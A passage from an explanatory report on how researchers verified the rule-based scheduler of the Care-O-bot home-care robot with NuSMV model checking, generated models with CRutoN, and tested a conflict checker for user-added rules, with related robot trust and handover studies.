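For the kitchen property, the second reading seems closer to the truth. The failure depends on endless interruptions, and in practice the robot would just arrive late. The Brahms model could not contain such a run, because its day ends at 6 p.m. The team could have tested this reading by checking whether the robot always reaches the kitchen on runs where the doorbell eventually stays silent for good (F G ¬*doorbell* in temporal logic), with similar conditions for the other sensors. A counterexample might have exposed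 a real fault in the rules; otherwise, the failure of property 3 would be only a matter of delay. Neither the paper nor Dixon's lectures report such a check.

The sofa property is different, because an ordinary event can make it fail. Suppose the person is in the kitchen and sends the robot to the sofa but leaves the fridge open. After half a minute, the fridge warning (priority 60) interrupts the trip (priority 40). The warning also sets GOAL-gotoSofa to false, which cancels the trip, and the robot then offers only to go to the kitchen or to wait. Unless something else later takes it to the sofa, it never carries out the instruction. None of the papers describes this run, but it follows from the published rules and priorities. Here the first reading is right, and the proof with the Brahms model succeeded because the model's environment did not include the fridge being left open.

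### Limits of the hand-made model

The model leaves out the person and lets the sensors take any value at any moment, so it covers everything a real person could do and much that nobody could. This makes the true results for properties 2, 6 and 7 stronger, because they hold whatever values the sensors take, but it makes the false results weaker, because a failing run might be impossible in the house. Dixon suggests adding the person's location to the model, so that the sofa could be occupied only when the person is near it, and treating the fridge door in a similar way.

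The model's timing is too coarse to distinguish a delay of ten seconds from one of ten hours. Every change in a chain takes one time step, so moving to another room takes as long as setting a flag, and nothing can interrupt the robot halfway there. This treatment of time may also make properties fail. In the rules Gainer lists, the behaviour S1-remindFridgeDoor resets GOAL-fridgeUserAlerted after five minutes so that the robot can repeat its warning. Dixon and colleagues do not explain how their model handles these five minutes. If it ignores them, an open fridge door could alone keep the robot from the kitchen for ever, whereas the real robot would have five minutes to get there.

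The model also simplifies the choice between behaviours of equal priority. The real robot chooses at random, whereas the model always puts them in the same order. To allow for every outcome, the team would have needed a separate case for each combination of eligible behaviours. Eight behaviours share priority 40, and those eight alone give 255 combinations. The number roughly doubles with each behaviour added, and Dixon considers this approach infeasible for more than a few behaviours. The fixed order excludes runs that the real robot could have, so in principle a property could hold in the model and fail in the house. This should not affect the three properties the team proved, since none of them depends on the order of tied behaviours.

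The translation of the rules into the model could also contain errors. The team tested it by stepping through the model interactively and by checking properties whose results they could predict. Seven correct predictions are some evidence that the model does what the team intended. But the predictions and the model came from the same understanding of the rules, so a misunderstanding could affect both. The team later discovered that they had misunderstood which behaviours can interrupt each other.

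The four false results are also less informative without counterexamples. The NuSMV result for property 3 shows that some run fails, but not that the doorbell or another interruption caused the failure. A mistake in the model that kept the robot out of the kitchen would have produced the same results for properties 3 and 4. If the mistake prevented the trip from starting, property 7 would also have been true, because its condition would never arise. Stepping through the model would probably have revealed such a large error, and Gainer later obtained the same seven results from a model that his software generated.

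## What did the proofs leave unchecked, and what did the team do next?

Every NuSMV result depends on the team's understanding of the robot's scheduler, which was wrong in one respect. The model lets a behaviour interrupt only those of strictly lower priority. In her 2015 lectures, Dixon reports that, according to recent discussions, behaviours of equal priority can also interrupt each other, "which we had not realised".

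She does not say how this affects the seven results, but the published priorities suggest fairly strongly that none would change, provided that behaviours marked as not interruptible stay that way. Properties 2 and 6 concern behaviours that nothing can interrupt, and in property 7 the fridge warning competes with a trip of lower priority, so a rule about ties affects none of them. The four false results stay false because the doorbell can still delay the robot.

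All seven verdicts should therefore stay the same, but properties 3 and 4, which concern reaching the kitchen, may now fail for a worse reason. The trip to the kitchen shares priority 40 with seven other interruptible behaviours, including the trip to the sofa. If the flags for both trips are true and the robot clears each flag only on arrival, it could switch back and forth between the trips and complete neither, even if nobody rang the doorbell or opened the fridge. The cause would then be the rules themselves, rather than the endless doorbell of the original model. Hertfordshire's researchers would probably have noticed if this happened often, and checking a model with the corrected scheduler could settle whether it can happen at all.

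Dixon reports only one small fault in the robot's rules, a wrongly set flag, which the team found by reading the rules. A model checker can reveal a fault only if it violates a property that someone has written down. The seven properties were mostly about scheduling, so a wrong flag elsewhere in the database would not have affected any of them. The modelling may still have helped the team find the fault, since translating 31 behaviours by hand requires reading every line.

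### Generating the model from the database

The Hertfordshire team had several sets of rules and kept revising them, so a handwritten model would soon be out of date. CRutoN, a program Gainer and colleagues presented in Turin in 2017, produces the NuSMV model from the database. Gainer explains how it works in his dissertation.

The rules in the database are short English sentences with no fixed syntax, such as "Time is between 00:00:00 and 16:59:00". CRutoN converts them into an intermediate form that lists the variables and behaviours. For each behaviour, this form records the priority, the preconditions, the actions in order, whether other behaviours can interrupt it, and whether the scheduler can select it or only another behaviour can call it. CRutoN then generates the NuSMV model from the intermediate form.

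The user must supply two files besides the rules. One describes the form of each kind of sentence, and the other identifies the parts that carry information. For the sentence above, the first file specifies the words "Time", "is" and "between", then a time, the word "and", and another time. The second file identifies items four and six as the start and end times. If the Hertfordshire team introduces a new kind of sentence, the user adds an entry to each file without changing the program.

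The database also spells one flag inconsistently, as GOAL-AnswerDoorBell in some places and GOAL-AnserDoorBell in others. CRutoN can automatically match names that are similar enough, or it can prompt the user. The user sets the similarity threshold, but a low one might merge two different flags.

In the NuSMV model, a list of cases determines the next value of each of the robot's variables. For example, if the third action of a behaviour turns the light yellow, one case sets *light* to yellow whenever that behaviour is at step 3. If no case applies, the variable keeps its value. Sensor readings can change freely, as in the handwritten model.

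CRutoN can also restore some of the timing that the team had left out by hand. For the warning that requires the fridge door to have been open for 30 seconds, it adds a counter that advances while the door is open and resets to zero when it closes. The warning becomes eligible only when the counter reaches its last value. The user chooses how many seconds each state represents, and by default CRutoN ignores any delay shorter than half that length. The time of day is still modelled crudely. It takes a random value at every step, so morning can follow evening and some runs never reach 5 p.m. The user can instead fix the time of day for a whole check.

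Gainer tried the program on the same 31 behaviours. It needed his help once, with a behaviour that had no preconditions, and the resulting model gave the same verdict as the handwritten one on all seven properties. The size comparison is less straightforward:

| Model | All combinations of values | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | Baseline | Fewest |
| CRutoN, default settings | About 8 times smaller | More than handwritten |
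| CRutoN, short delays kept | About twice as large | More than handwritten |

The generated models have more reachable states because they take more steps to do the same thing. When the person picks an option on the touch screen, the handwritten model sets all the affected flags at once, whereas CRutoN's models set them one at a time.

The matching verdicts are good evidence that the handwritten model contains no slip serious enough to change a result. They are weaker evidence that either model matches the robot. Gainer had studied the handwritten model closely, and his account of the scheduler contains the same mistake about equal priorities. He also listed nine properties that any generated model should satisfy, and used many of them as tests. Under one of these, a running behaviour continues to its next action unless a behaviour of *higher* priority interrupts it. This would hold in the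 model but not on the robot, so the test could not expose the mistake.

Gainer then tried a second set of rules from Hertfordshire and could describe every new kind of sentence in it. A researcher who planned to use CRutoN rated its degree of automation 9.5 out of 10. CRutoN still assumes that the behaviours offered on the touch screen have no preconditions, which was true of both sets of rules but may not be true of other sets. Dixon adds that it works only for databases with this general structure, so a robot that makes decisions in another way would need a new translator.

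### Rules that residents add

A model of the default rules also becomes incomplete as soon as a user adds a new one. Hertfordshire built an interface called Teach-Me that lets users do this. The user first chooses what the robot should do, such as go to the kitchen entrance and say "The kettle is on, are you making tea?", and then when it should do it, such as whenever the kettle is on. After a final review, the new behaviour goes into the database.

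Dixon gives an example of two rules that someone might add on different days, "If it is 2pm remind me to watch my favourite TV programme" and "If it is 2pm remind me to take my medicine." At 2 p.m. both become eligible with the same priority, and the scheduler picks one because the robot carries out only one behaviour at a time. If the robot is still talking about television when the time condition expires, it may never mention the medicine. A missed reminder is a greater danger than the conflicts the Hertfordshire team wanted the software to flag, in which the robot would try to say two things at once or move to two places at once.

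The team considered running a model checker whenever a resident entered a rule. It also considered a theorem prover, which tries to derive the property from a logical description of the system. Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, write that counterexamples would have been too complex to explain to users. The team instead built a much simpler program, the Behaviour Checker, which compares only the preconditions and priorities of each pair of behaviours and takes less than a second.

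The comparison depends on whether one behaviour's preconditions are all among the other's. Call the behaviours *A* and *B*, where *A* has the same priority as *B* or a higher one:

| | *A* has higher priority | Equal priority |
|---|---|---|
| All of *A*'s preconditions are among *B*'s | *A* overrides *B* | *A* interferes with *B* |
| All of *B*'s preconditions are among *A*'s | *A* potentially overrides *B* | *A* potentially interferes with *B* |

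Suppose *A* sends the robot to the kitchen if the fridge door is open, with priority 30. *B* sends it to the sofa to announce the open door if the door is open *and* someone is sitting there, with priority 10. Whenever *B* is eligible, *A* is too, and *A* has the higher priority, so *B* never runs. With equal priorities, *B* may or may not run. In the second row of the table, *A* has the extra conditions, so it prevents *B* from running only when those hold as well.

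The two reminders at 2 p.m. have the same single precondition and equal priority, so each interferes with the other and the user gets a warning. But the definitions miss other conflicts, such as one between the medicine reminder and a rule that sends the robot to the kitchen when the kettle is on. If the kettle is on at 2 p.m., the robot has to choose between the two rules, but the user gets no warning because neither rule's preconditions include the other's. Koay and colleagues accept that their method gives less assurance than a model checker that explores every state.

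A resident also cannot resolve a conflict by giving the medicine reminder a higher priority, because Teach-Me assigns every new behaviour the same priority to keep the interface simple. Dixon's lectures list that priority as zero, which would rank a resident's medicine reminder below even the robot's built-in offer to watch television.

### Testing the warnings on 20 people

Koay and colleagues tested the warnings in the Robot House with 11 women and 9 men aged 26 to 69. Eight had programmed robots before. Each participant played a newly hired technician at a fictitious company, Acme Care Robots, complete with white laboratory coat. After practising on three simple behaviours, they had to set up the Care-O-bot for "Ethel", an imaginary older woman, following instructions that contained two planted conflicts:

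- When the kettle is on, the robot should go to the kitchen and raise its tray. Another instruction has it ask whether Ethel is making tea and then go to the sofa.
- When the fridge door is open, the robot should go to the kitchen and raise its tray. Another instruction has it announce that the door is open.

Each participant met one conflict with the Behaviour Checker on and the other with it off, and half had it on first. Both times, they tried their rules on the real robot. With the checker on, a screen named the two behaviours, listed the conditions they shared and offered ways to resolve the conflict. With it off, participants saw only that the robot had failed to do something they had just taught it.

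After each part, participants filled in a questionnaire, answering twelve questions on a five-point scale. Ten were general questions about usability, adapted from a standard scale. The other two were about conflicts and covered whether the system had helped participants to resolve inconsistencies in the instructions and to understand how behaviours can interfere with each other.

Dixon showed draft results in her 2020 talk. General usability scores were about the same with and without the checker, so the warnings did not make Teach-Me noticeably harder to use. Participants rated the system higher with the checker on, both for resolving inconsistencies (p < 0.01) and for understanding interference (p < 0.05). Gender, earlier contact with robots and programming experience made no significant difference. In the published article, Koay and colleagues likewise report that the warnings helped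 participants understand the problem, and that technical background had no significant influence.

Dixon goes further on her slide, concluding that users needed no technical background. With only eight programmers and twelve others, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two groups. The participants were also mostly computer science postgraduates or people who had already asked to meet the robots, so they are a poor guide to how a frail resident or a busy carer would cope. The two questions measured whether people *felt* they understood, which is easier to achieve than resolving the conflict correctly. Koay and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and point out that the Robot House is a more controlled setting than a home with its own residents.

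### Movement, sensors and people

The Behaviour Checker, like the model checkers, deals only with rules. Simulation and physical trials were needed to test whether the robot's wheels, arm and sensors work as the rules require. The clearest evidence of what such tests can add comes from BERT, a humanoid robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that hands table legs to a person assembling a table.

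BERT should let go of the leg only if its sensors show that the person is looking at it, has a hand in the right place and is pulling gently. The team built a formal model of this handover, with probabilities and time limits, and checked it with PRISM, a model checker that can calculate how likely an outcome is. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers should succeed, which neither SPIN nor NuSMV could have checked.

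In simulation, the gripper sometimes failed and the robot dropped the leg, which the formal model had not included as a possible event. The team then had ten people carry out ten handovers each with the real robot. The pressure and location sensors sometimes reported that a person's grip or hand position was wrong when it was right, an error that neither the formal model nor the simulation had included.

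The Care-O-bot models don't account for sensor failures either. BERT's trials suggest that a few dozen runs with real people can reveal faults that more model checking would not find, though they don't show how often the Care-O-bot's sensors fail. Dixon also considers formal verification a poor choice for some requirements, such as limits on a robot's speed or on how close it comes to a person.

User studies were meant to show how people respond to a robot that goes wrong. Dixon's lectures summarise an experiment that Maha Salem and colleagues at Hertfordshire published in 2015 as *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* Forty people visited the Robot House while the householder was supposedly away, and met Sunflower, a different robot from the Care-O-bot. It worked properly for some of them, but for the others it moved erratically and did not respond correctly when they asked for a certain type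 of music.

The robot then asked participants to help set the table. It also made some odder requests, asking them to throw away the householder's personal letters, pour juice into a plant and log in to the householder's laptop. The robot's errors seem to have made people think it less reliable and trustworthy, but they did not appear to affect whether people did as it asked. That depended more on the task, particularly on whether the effects could be undone.

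This was one short encounter with a robot in somebody else's house, and people may behave differently at home after months of living with one. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on users as a safeguard, because a resident who has seen the robot make mistakes may still follow its next instruction. None of the properties the team checked on the Care-O-bot limits what the robot may ask a person to do.

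### Dixon's assessment in 2020

By 2020, when she gave the talk *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, Dixon had moved to the University of Manchester and was working on robots for hazardous environments. In the talk, she described the NuSMV properties as at least "a sanity check" on scheduling, priorities and interruptions. She said it would be better to check properties that come from the robot's requirements, as she had also said in 2015. Webster and colleagues had taken their four Brahms properties from requirements.

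Dixon thinks properties should ideally come from a specification or from safety standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots. The team had no specification for the Care-O-bot, so they wrote properties that describe what the rules do more than what a resident needs. Dixon also suggested that a different model checker could handle uncertainty or time limits better.

Her talk also covers a way of joining up the different kinds of checking, taken from later work on space robots. Engineers divide the robot's software into components, such as vision, planning and the interface to the hardware. For each one, they write down what it assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output. If the assumption *A* holds for the input *i*, the guarantee *G* must eventually hold for the output *o*:

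`A(i) → F G(o)`

Each component can then be checked by whatever method suits it, such as model checking for a planner and simulation for the hardware interface. The assumptions of one component should follow from the guarantees of the one before it.

The Care-O-bot team did not work this way, but its NuSMV model relies on one such unstated guarantee from the navigation software. Written out, the guarantee would be that the robot eventually reaches any destination it receives, assuming a clear route exists. Engineers could then test this in simulation and in the house, where a chair left in a doorway would violate the assumption.
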